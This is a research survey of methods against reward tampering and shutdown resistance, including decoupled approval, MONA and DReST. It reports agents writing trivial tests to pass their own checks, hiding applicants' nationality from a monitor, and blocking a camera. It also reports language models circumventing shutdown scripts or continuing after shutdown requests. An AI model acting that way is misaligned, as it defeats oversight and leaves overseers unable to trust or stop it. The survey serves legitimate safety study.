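Suppose an agent can work, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever the supervisor is judging. In ordinary training the supervisor judges the action taken, so pressing scores 10 and working scores 1, and the agent learns to press. With decoupling, the observed scores are:

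| Action taken | Score if the supervisor judges "work" | Score if the supervisor judges "press" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 11 | 10 |

If the agent chooses each action half the time, "work" averages 6 points and "press" averages 5, so training favours work. The average for work is always 1 point higher, however often the agent presses, because the button raises both averages equally.

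Now suppose the button raises the score only when the supervisor is judging "press". Then "work" always scores 1 and "press" averages 5 at even odds, so training again favors pressing. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and say they probably make the premise too strong for many real settings. They also suspect that the method could still work if the agent rarely tries such an action, and the example supports this. If the agent presses with probability p, "press" averages 10p, which is below 1 whenever p is below 10%, so training would push p down further.

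### Tests in a simulated world

The researchers tested the method in REALab, a 3D environment in which the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback. The agent can push or throw these blocks. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10. A network trained on secure rewards replaced the supervisor and was not designed to penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

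| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with one-step approval. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered only when they met the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling cut the policy-gradient agent's tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that could not corrupt its feedback. That agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental.

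The detector shows the risk of penalising tampering instead of removing the incentive. It caught nearly all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The numbers are averages over two training runs, which differed by less than 3 percentage points except under ordinary reward. In a second task, all the approval-trained agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. The simulated supervisor in that task did penalise tampering, so the result is weak evidence about decoupling. A broader test used 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 4 actions each. Decoupled policy-gradient training reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return in all of them, and ordinary approval training did so in 35%.

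The policy-gradient guarantee therefore held when tested. The method worked even though REALab doesn't strictly satisfy the proof's premise about corruption. Like the present-reward designs, the method needs a stable feedback mechanism, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. REALab's blocks are not very stable, since random movements often shift them. A constant shift in every score did little harm to the approval-trained agents' performance, but agents that learned by imitation got the wrong instructions from the shifted blocks and earned between a quarter and half of their usual return.

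### How Q-learning can bring the incentive back

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's score and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Uesato and colleagues found that independent sampling alone does not protect Q-learning against tampering. In the button example, the agent's estimates favoured pressing the button on almost every step.

This happens because the policy changes during training. Suppose training has two equally long phases, and the agent presses 90% of the time in the first and 10% in the second. In the first phase, the button adds 9 points to the average score, so "work" averages 10 and "press" averages 9. In the second, it adds 1 point, so "work" averages 2 and "press" averages 1. Although "work" scores higher in both phases, the supervisor mostly judges "press" in the first, when scores are high, and "work" in the second, when they are low. Pooled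 over both phases, "press" averages 8.2 and "work" averages 2.8.

The fix scales each update in inverse proportion to how often the supervisor judges that action, so that every action's estimate moves at the same average rate. The researchers prove that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval. They ran each version 100 times from random starting estimates. The corrected version favoured work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, the uncorrected version in 15 runs, and approval without decoupling in none.

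The graphical test would not reveal this failure if the diagram covered only one step. The action being judged has no causal effect on the corruption. The two become correlated because both depend on a policy that changes over time, and analyzing the objective alone would not reveal that.

In REALab, the tampering rate was 12% with the correction and 19% without it. Even with the correction, the rate was twice that with secure feedback. The correction's proof covers only agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action, and these agents used neural networks. The researchers suggest that the networks weakened the correction, but they don't rule out other causes. This outcome is best described as "premise failed", though the evidence is thin.

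### From simulations to language models

Decoupled approval is harder for a supervisor than ordinary approval, because the supervisor must judge actions whose results never occur. The experiments avoided this difficulty by using a network as the supervisor, and they ran for about 100 million steps, far more than people could score. Uesato and colleagues list both as limitations, along with the assumption that approval is accurate. They also leave open whether an agent that never gains from tampering in training might still tamper in new situations.

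No published work appears to test decoupled approval or the present-reward designs on a language model. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) comes closest. It trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer a question and then grade their own answer. In one condition the grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of quality. The second condition stops the grade from affecting the reward, but it doesn't involve judging a separately sampled action, as decoupled approval does.

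The effect was largest when the models wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. When the grade was the reward, one of the models soon graded itself at about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With the external reward, quality was about 0.20. The external reward also reduced the gap between grade and quality from about 0.92 to 0.55, so the models still overrated their summaries when doing so didn't raise their reward. On arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where the right answer is clear, the gap closed or reversed.

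Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it. In a causal diagram, this would be another path from the grade to something the model is trying to achieve, and cutting the link between the grade and the reward would not remove that path.

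## Training an agent only on its next step

Decoupled approval scores an agent one action at a time, and in REALab this one-step scoring prevented more tampering than the decoupling did. One-step training is useful even without decoupling because many exploits need at least two steps, one to prepare the exploit and another to collect the reward.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 0.1 points for the quality of the tests and up to 1 point for the share of them that the program passes. Thorough tests earn the full 0.1, but the program passes only 70% of them. Trivial tests earn 0.09 because they look a little odd, but the program passes them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from both steps, so trivial tests are worth 1.09 and thorough tests 0.8, and the agent learns to write trivial tests. If training adjusts each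 step using only that step's reward, trivial tests are worth 0.09 and thorough tests 0.1, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. The reward for passing the tests no longer affects how it writes them.

Researchers call this myopic, or short-sighted, training. On its own, it would also remove any reason for the agent to do useful work that pays off later. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), addresses this by adding a reward for actions that look useful for the future.

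### The objective

In state s, an ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises its expected total reward,

r(s, a) + γr(s′, a′) + γ²r(s″, a″) + …

A MONA agent maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. Any foresight that training rewards therefore comes from the overseer. If a plan would work for reasons the overseer doesn't understand, its early steps earn no extra approval. The overseer doesn't have to recognise an exploit to prevent it, as long as its early steps don't look better than honest work.

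Farquhar and colleagues also prove two results about such an agent's performance. If the approval equals the future reward expected under an optimal policy, the MONA agent is optimal too, because at every step it maximises the same quantity as that policy. If the approval equals the future reward that a human expert would expect, the agent does at least as well as the expert, since it can always copy the expert's action and sometimes finds a better one.

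Both results measure performance by the observed reward. If that reward has an exploit, approval computed from a policy that is optimal for that reward would teach the agent the exploit. The method's safety therefore depends on where the approval comes from.

### The proof from the diagram

A control incentive on a variable requires a directed path from the decision through it to a reward. Write sᵢ for the state that the action aᵢ immediately produces. In ordinary training all later rewards count, and for every later step j the diagram contains the path

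aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

An ordinary agent can therefore have an incentive to control every later state and reward. For a MONA agent choosing aᵢ, only two rewards count, and the paths to them are

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ

The action still affects later states and rewards, but no arrow runs from these to either of the two rewards in the training objective. So the agent can have a control incentive on sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ but not on any later state or reward (Theorem 3.1).

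The theorem depends on the premise that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. It does not rule out single-step exploits, because the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself. For example, the agent could make a bad action look good to the overseer or tell people what they want to hear.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a MONA agent will never carry out a longer exploit. The preparation might score well for other reasons, and the agent could then exploit the result one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, but they could not prove that short-sighted training rules out any particular class of exploits. A model may also have habits or goals from other training. For example, if developers have given it a lasting character, it might pursue an exploit that MONA never rewarded.

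### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from later steps affected the training of earlier ones. Two of the settings used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then a solution. A fixed copy of Gemini graded the tests for validity and correctness, but it wasn't instructed to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. The solution's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems, evaluated on 500 others, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

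After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting its own tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It earned less observed reward than the ordinary agent but did better on hidden, high-quality tests. The researchers confirmed that the MONA agent had tried the exploit during training, so its better behaviour wasn't just a failure to discover it.

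It is less obvious why the MONA agent preferred thorough tests, since ten copies of a correct test are all correct. Filan asked about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a 2025 interview with one of MONA's authors. Lindner thought the grader probably favoured fuller tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, but Lindner expected that trivial and thorough tests would then score about the same, so the model's initial habits would determine which kind it wrote. The theorem explains why MONA doesn't favour trivial tests, but the preference for thorough ones had to come from the grader or the model.

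The model could also exploit the coding task in a single step, by writing a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Lindner said this sometimes happened, more often with ordinary training than with MONA, and that the length penalty was meant to discourage it.

In the loan task, the model rewrote a fictional loan application without the applicant's nationality, then read only the rewritten version and accepted or rejected the application. A separate model penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent using cash flow alone could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

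Over five seeds, the ordinary agent scored well above that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, so the agent was passing nationality to the second step in a form the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, but the ordinary agent still hid it. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, which would mean that the monitor's penalty didn't cause the concealment.

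They also checked whether this exploit needed both steps, by giving the agent's rewritten applications to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy could use the hidden information almost as well as the agent. Later the agent did much better than the copy, so it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

The third setting was a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole, and the intended task was to push one box into the hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 points per step, so it could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The researchers based the approval on each position's future value under a policy that did the task as intended.

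With exact planning, the one-step agent did the task properly, and other agents blocked the camera more often the further ahead they planned. Adding noise to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a planning horizon long enough to do the task but too short for the exploit. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. In practice, designers would not know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

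The researchers repeated the comparison using neural networks trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. On average over ten trials, MONA agents learned the intended behaviour, while ordinary agents learned to block the camera. The researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always used the exploit. The agent unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This second test is better evidence about the incentive than training from scratch, because the agent already knew how to cheat.

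The researchers also tried an auction game, expecting ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders experimented with collusion but went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Since ordinary training did not produce a lasting exploit, the game couldn't test whether MONA prevents one.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could get more accurate approval scores by letting another model finish the task and scoring the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each rewritten application to a frozen model, which no longer learns, and using the reward for its decision as the approval score. Since the frozen model is not the agent's future self, the agent can't arrange a code with it in advance.

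The exploit came back anyway. The agent learned to write applications that led the frozen model to use nationality without being told it. This version adds a path to the diagram:

rewritten application → frozen model's decision → approval

The theorem requires approval that does not depend on what happens after the action. In this version approval did depend on it, so the outcome is "premise failed".

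The researchers rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to imagine finishing the task themselves and approve actions that would help them do so. This is very restrictive, so the researchers usually prefer overseers to judge how useful an action would be if the agent continued, without watching it continue.

A prediction market would be more accurate but riskier. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the action without knowing why it works. Running the task to its end in a simulator is riskier still. If the overseer lets the agent finish the real task and passes the resulting rewards back to earlier steps, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

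### A reproduction and a learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examined the grid experiment using the released code and data. In the original PPO results, the ordinary agent used the exploit in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never used the exploit and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. These figures come from the stored results of the original training runs, so they confirm the published comparison but do not independently replicate it. Heath did rerun the exact-planning version.

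Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the exploit, and the reward was the difference between the two. The best agent never used the exploit but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations used a single seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The pilot therefore leaves MONA with learned approval untested. The classifiers also needed examples of the exploit, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise the exploit.

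MONA's guarantee held in all three of the original test settings when approval did not depend on outcomes. The researchers built these simple tasks to make exploits likely. Lindner told Filan that the team had wanted more realistic demonstrations, but language models at the time were too poor at multi-step tasks for reinforcement learning to work well.

### When short-sighted learners pursue long-term gains

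MONA's theorem describes the objective, and a learning algorithm may not follow that objective exactly. Before MONA, Krueger and colleagues showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defect | −1 | −0.5 |

Each defection gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next move. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor was zero, so only the current reward counted and the agent should defect. Agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always did.

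Adding population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms, changed the result. This method trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, many agents learned to cooperate, even though each one still learned only from its current reward.

Krueger and colleagues suggest two causes. The first applies when several moves pass between replacements. Agents that cooperate throughout then earn higher rewards than agents that defect throughout, so the program copies the cooperators and thereby selects for long-term results, even though the individual agents ignore them. The second could explain why cooperation also appeared when replacement happened after every move. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move, so it tends to have a higher reward when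 the program compares agents.

This correlation can mislead a Q-learning agent even without a population and with a discount factor of zero. The agent mostly repeats its last move, so it mainly compares cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when the first state was hard-coded and the agent was given a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting. Without these, it always learned to defect. A similarly misleading correlation led a Q-learning agent to press the button under decoupled approval.

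In a similar test, a program had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero. Predicting a value above 0.5 for one number increased the current error but made the other number perfectly predictable on the next step. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this, but programs trained with population-based training often did.

None of these experiments used approval, so they don't test MONA directly, but they do show how one premise of its proof can fail. The proof assumes that training responds only to the current step's rewards, while population-based training also selects based on later results. A developer who trained several MONA agents and kept the one that finished the most tasks would be adding a similar kind of selection.

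### Context swapping

As a remedy, the researchers rotated the agents through parallel copies of the environment, so that each agent faces the consequences of another agent's last move. An agent that cooperates then raises a competitor's score relative to its own, so population-based training no longer favours cooperation. Rotation also removes the correlation between an agent's current move and the previous move in its environment, and no Q-learning agent trained this way learned to cooperate most of the time. In the population-based tests, cooperation fell almost to the level of ordinary training, though it still reached 20% in some cases with small populations and frequent replacement.

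Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender. The experiment used 20 recommenders trained in parallel, each with its own copy of the user population, and was repeated 20 times. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations visited less often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%.

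Swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes, and it slowed learning when the researchers used it without population-based training. They think this is because the users in each copy of the simulation develop different interests, so what a recommender learns in one copy may be wrong in the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, every copy has the same rules and best move, so an agent can move between copies without relearning anything.

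### The debate over short-sighted training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training offers little protection if the overseer's approval takes the future into account. In an example Filan takes from Ngo, an AI system writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The overseer judges the opening paragraph by imagining the rest of the book, which contains pro-AI propaganda. If the overseer finds the propaganda persuasive, or expects it to sell, the opening paragraph gets a high score. The agent then learns a long-term manipulative plan from one-step rewards.

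The objection also has a mathematical form. Take any approval function M(s, a) and define an ordinary reward by

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The long-term value of an action is its reward plus γ times the best value available next. If those values are given by M, the two γ terms cancel and leave M(s, a). So M is the optimal long-term value function for R, and a short-sighted agent maximising M has the same optimal policies as a far-sighted agent maximising R. Short-sighted training therefore does not rule out any policy by itself. What matters is which approval scores overseers actually give.

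Lindner accepts that a harmful policy could be optimal under MONA but thinks training is unlikely to find it. The overseer would have to approve of each preparatory step more than the honest alternative, and such steps usually look strange or pointless to someone who doesn't know their purpose.

Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic case in which an AI system designs chemicals, and one of them happens to make the overseer slightly woozy and easier to please. The overseer foresees giving a good rating later and so gives one now. Training then favours slightly stronger versions, and every step is locally rewarded. Lindner had no argument that MONA would prevent this, and said that here the future outcome affects the approval. They agreed that the danger is greatest when overseers can foresee a high reward but not the bad means of getting it. Lindner expected this to be rare when people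 just think a plan through, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

The other disagreement is about how much MONA limits an agent's performance. A MONA overseer must judge actions before seeing their results, which is hard when the best actions are surprising. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a mistake, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still detect and fix those systems' exploits.

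Lindner expects MONA agents to surpass their overseers, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they wouldn't have thought of. Filan suggested measuring this by training a Go program to win the approval of a second program that plays like a strong amateur, and seeing how much better than the second program it becomes.

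## Making an agent indifferent to being switched off

A MONA agent earns nothing for later steps, so it has no reason to make sure it will still be running then. An agent that plans ahead usually has a reason to. Suppose a robot will earn 10 points if it keeps running and 2 if someone switches it off, and the two are equally likely. If it leaves the switch alone, it earns 6 points on average. If it disables the switch, it earns 9 points for certain, because the effort lowers the 10 points by 1. The robot therefore disables the switch.

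Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve more if it keeps running. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, sets three requirements for a solution. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, it should not try to stop the button from being pressed or to get it pressed, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

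Language models sometimes resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this resistance this argument explains. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models got around the script in 88% to 95% of trials. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that still clearer instructions removed the resistance completely, even when the model was told it would be wiped and replaced. They attribute the original behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

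In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and let seven recent models check that each request was genuine. The models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the source of the sessions. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine but carried on, citing unfinished work.

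### Compensating the agent for shutting down

Designers could reward the agent for shutting down, but the amount would have to be exactly right. If the reward is too low, the agent will give up some reward elsewhere to prevent people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will try to get the button pressed. With a reward of 20 points in the example above, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and getting someone to press it is worth 20. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose so that people switch it off. A reward of exactly 10 would work at first, but would become too low as soon as the agent's prospects improved.

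*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed a self-adjusting term in an AI system's utility function. The motivating example is a system that its makers can blow up if it turns against them. If the system values the explosion exactly as much as carrying on, it has no reason to seize the detonator.

Soares and colleagues give a version for a shutdown button. Write T(a) for the task score that the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button, and S(a) for the score it expects for shutting down properly if somebody does. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a compensation of T(a) − S(a). If the probability of a press is p, action a is worth

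(1 − p) · T(a) + p · [S(a) + T(a) − S(a)] = T(a).

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent will not give up any task score to change p. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 10 points whether or not anyone presses it, because the compensation adds 8 to the shutdown score of 2. Disabling the button is worth only 9. After a press, the compensation is already fixed, so the agent can raise its score only by shutting down properly.

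### What the compensation also cancels

By the same calculation, the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery and can save 0.1 points of effort by leaving out the code that stops the machines. The task is then worth 10.1 points. If somebody presses the button, the machines keep running and the shutdown score is −1,000. But the compensation rises to 1,010.1, so the agent still ends up with 10.1. Soares and colleagues prove that it will accept any such trade, however small the saving and however bad the shutdown.

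Before any press, the agent also acts as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, which can give it a reason to press the button itself. In an example by Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so T(a) is 10, and the compensation gives the agent 10 points after tails too. An agent without access to its own button might commit to behaving destructively after bad luck so that people press it.

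Armstrong's original paper recommended an event like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability would stay constant. A button that people press in response to what they see doesn't meet this condition. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypotheticals might fix the coin problem. They are less hopeful about the machinery problem, because compensating the agent for lost shutdown value is central to the method. They mention a later version by Armstrong that avoids this problem, but that agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

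### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

The agents above calculate the value of every action in advance, but a learning agent can acquire an aversion to interruptions without doing so. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside to keep it dry, so it gets no reward. Working outside then gives an average reward of about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

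Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions, not as an event in its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, two common methods move their estimate of the action's value towards different targets:

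Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest estimated value of any action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ · (the estimated value of the action actually taken in s′)

If an operator forces the agent to take a poor action in s′, Sarsa counts that action against the earlier choice that led there. Q-learning uses the best available action in s′, whatever the agent actually did, so the override doesn't affect the target. Researchers call Q-learning off-policy because it can learn the value of one policy while following another.

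The proof that Sarsa is not safely interruptible uses two states. In the first, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to the second for a reward of 1 and keep earning 1 per step there. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 in total and moving is worth 2. If an operator almost always forces the agent back from the second state, at a reward of 0, moving is worth only about 1.33. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

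The proof for Q-learning requires a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action. Interruptions therefore can't be certain during learning, although their probability may approach 1. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could also be safe. Those methods include policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO, which developers now use to train language models.

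Leike and colleagues (2017) tested this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated environments. The agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted at a square on its way to a goal, but it can first detour to a button that disables the interruptions. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), Rainbow allowed the interruptions, as the theory predicts, while A2C learned to resist them. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning with neural networks, and A2C is a policy-gradient method that learns from its own actions.

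### Uncertainty about what people want

In the designs so far, the agent ignores the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give it a reason to value the switch. A robot is considering an action whose worth to a human is U, and it doesn't know U. It can act without asking, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off otherwise. The robot's three options are therefore worth

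E[U], 0, and E[max(U, 0)].

Asking the human is never worth less than acting or switching off, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0. Asking is worth strictly more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose U is 10 with probability 80% and −20 with probability 20%. Acting is worth 8 − 4 = 4 points on average, and asking is worth 8, because the human prevents the bad case.

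The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability q, asking is worth 8(1 − q) − 4q, which is more than 4 only when q is below one third. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it will ask only when q is below about 2%. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human must be for it to ask. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that it depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with an imperfectly rational human, a robot that has no uncertainty will disable the switch.

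Three later works drop other premises:

- Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, drops the premise that designers gave the robot a correct model of what people might want. If the model leaves out the possibility that an action is harmful, the robot will treat an order to stop as a human mistake.
- Garber and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the premise that the human knows everything the robot knows. A human who can't see that a plan is safe may stop it, so the robot may serve the human better by not asking. This can happen even when the human is perfectly rational, and allowing limited communication can make the robot defer less.
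- Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the premise that the robot values information. Free information can't hurt an agent that maximises expected utility, but an AI system might decide by another rule. Neth adds that even a robot that values learning may not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

Soares and colleagues anticipated Carey's point. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

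Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that an urgent request to stop is strong evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and that many agents would change their plans on hearing it. Failing to do exactly what people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that nearly all agents would resist shutdown. But it assumes the agent cares about people's wishes, and designers want a shutdown switch partly in case it doesn't.

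### Agents without preferences about when they stop

Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the agent has the wrong goals. The theorems showing that agents will try to prevent or cause shutdown assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. For example, the agent should prefer collecting three coins in ten steps to two coins in ten steps, but have no preference between either of these and anything that takes twenty steps.

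An agent can lack a preference between two things without valuing them equally. If an agent values a short and a long trajectory equally, adding one coin to the long one makes the agent prefer it, whereas an agent with no preference between them still has none. So the designer doesn't need the exact balance of payoffs that utility indifference requires. Thornley and colleagues define these terms by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

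They train this behaviour with a reward called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same small environment many times in a row and can't tell which run it is in. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen a trajectory of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of this length. Because of the division by m, a long trajectory with many coins earns no more reward than a short one with few. The power of λ reduces the reward for a length each time the agent repeats it.

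Suppose there are two lengths and two runs, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. The first run earns 1. The second earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if the agent repeats the length, and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.05, if it switches. Always choosing the same length therefore earns about 1.95 in total. The agent can't switch on purpose because the runs look the same to it, so its best policy is to choose each length with probability 0.5, which earns slightly more than 2 on average.

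Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy maximising expected reward over two or more runs is maximally neutral and maximally useful. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when the agent chooses each of two lengths half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

Outside such environments, an agent's actions usually make an early shutdown more or less likely rather than determining the trajectory outright. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that an agent with the intended preferences, together with some other conditions, will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It will therefore never give up anything it values to make a later shutdown more likely. This doesn't rule out resistance that requires no such sacrifice.

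### Experiments with DReST

Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents in nine gridworlds, each with coins and a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to be useful and neutral in those gridworlds. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks and tested them in gridworlds they had not seen, with five random seeds per method. Neutrality was 0 for agents trained on ordinary rewards, but with DReST it was 0.75 for agents trained with PPO and 0.77 for A2C. DReST agents scored 0.74 on usefulness with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 for PPO and 0.64 for A2C under ordinary rewards. The researchers had not expected usefulness to improve, and they suggest that random choices reduce overfitting.

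They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on descriptions of such gridworlds, and it reached a neutrality of 0.97. When offered the chance to keep running longer by influencing a human overseer, it did so on 47% of 100 prompts, compared with 91% for a model trained on ordinary rewards.

An updated account on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports tests on two larger models. The researchers trained the models on choices between guaranteed outcomes, then tested them on gambles in which a model could make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so raised the model's overall expected score but lowered its score for each possible shutdown time, so an agent of the kind Thornley describes would decline to do it.

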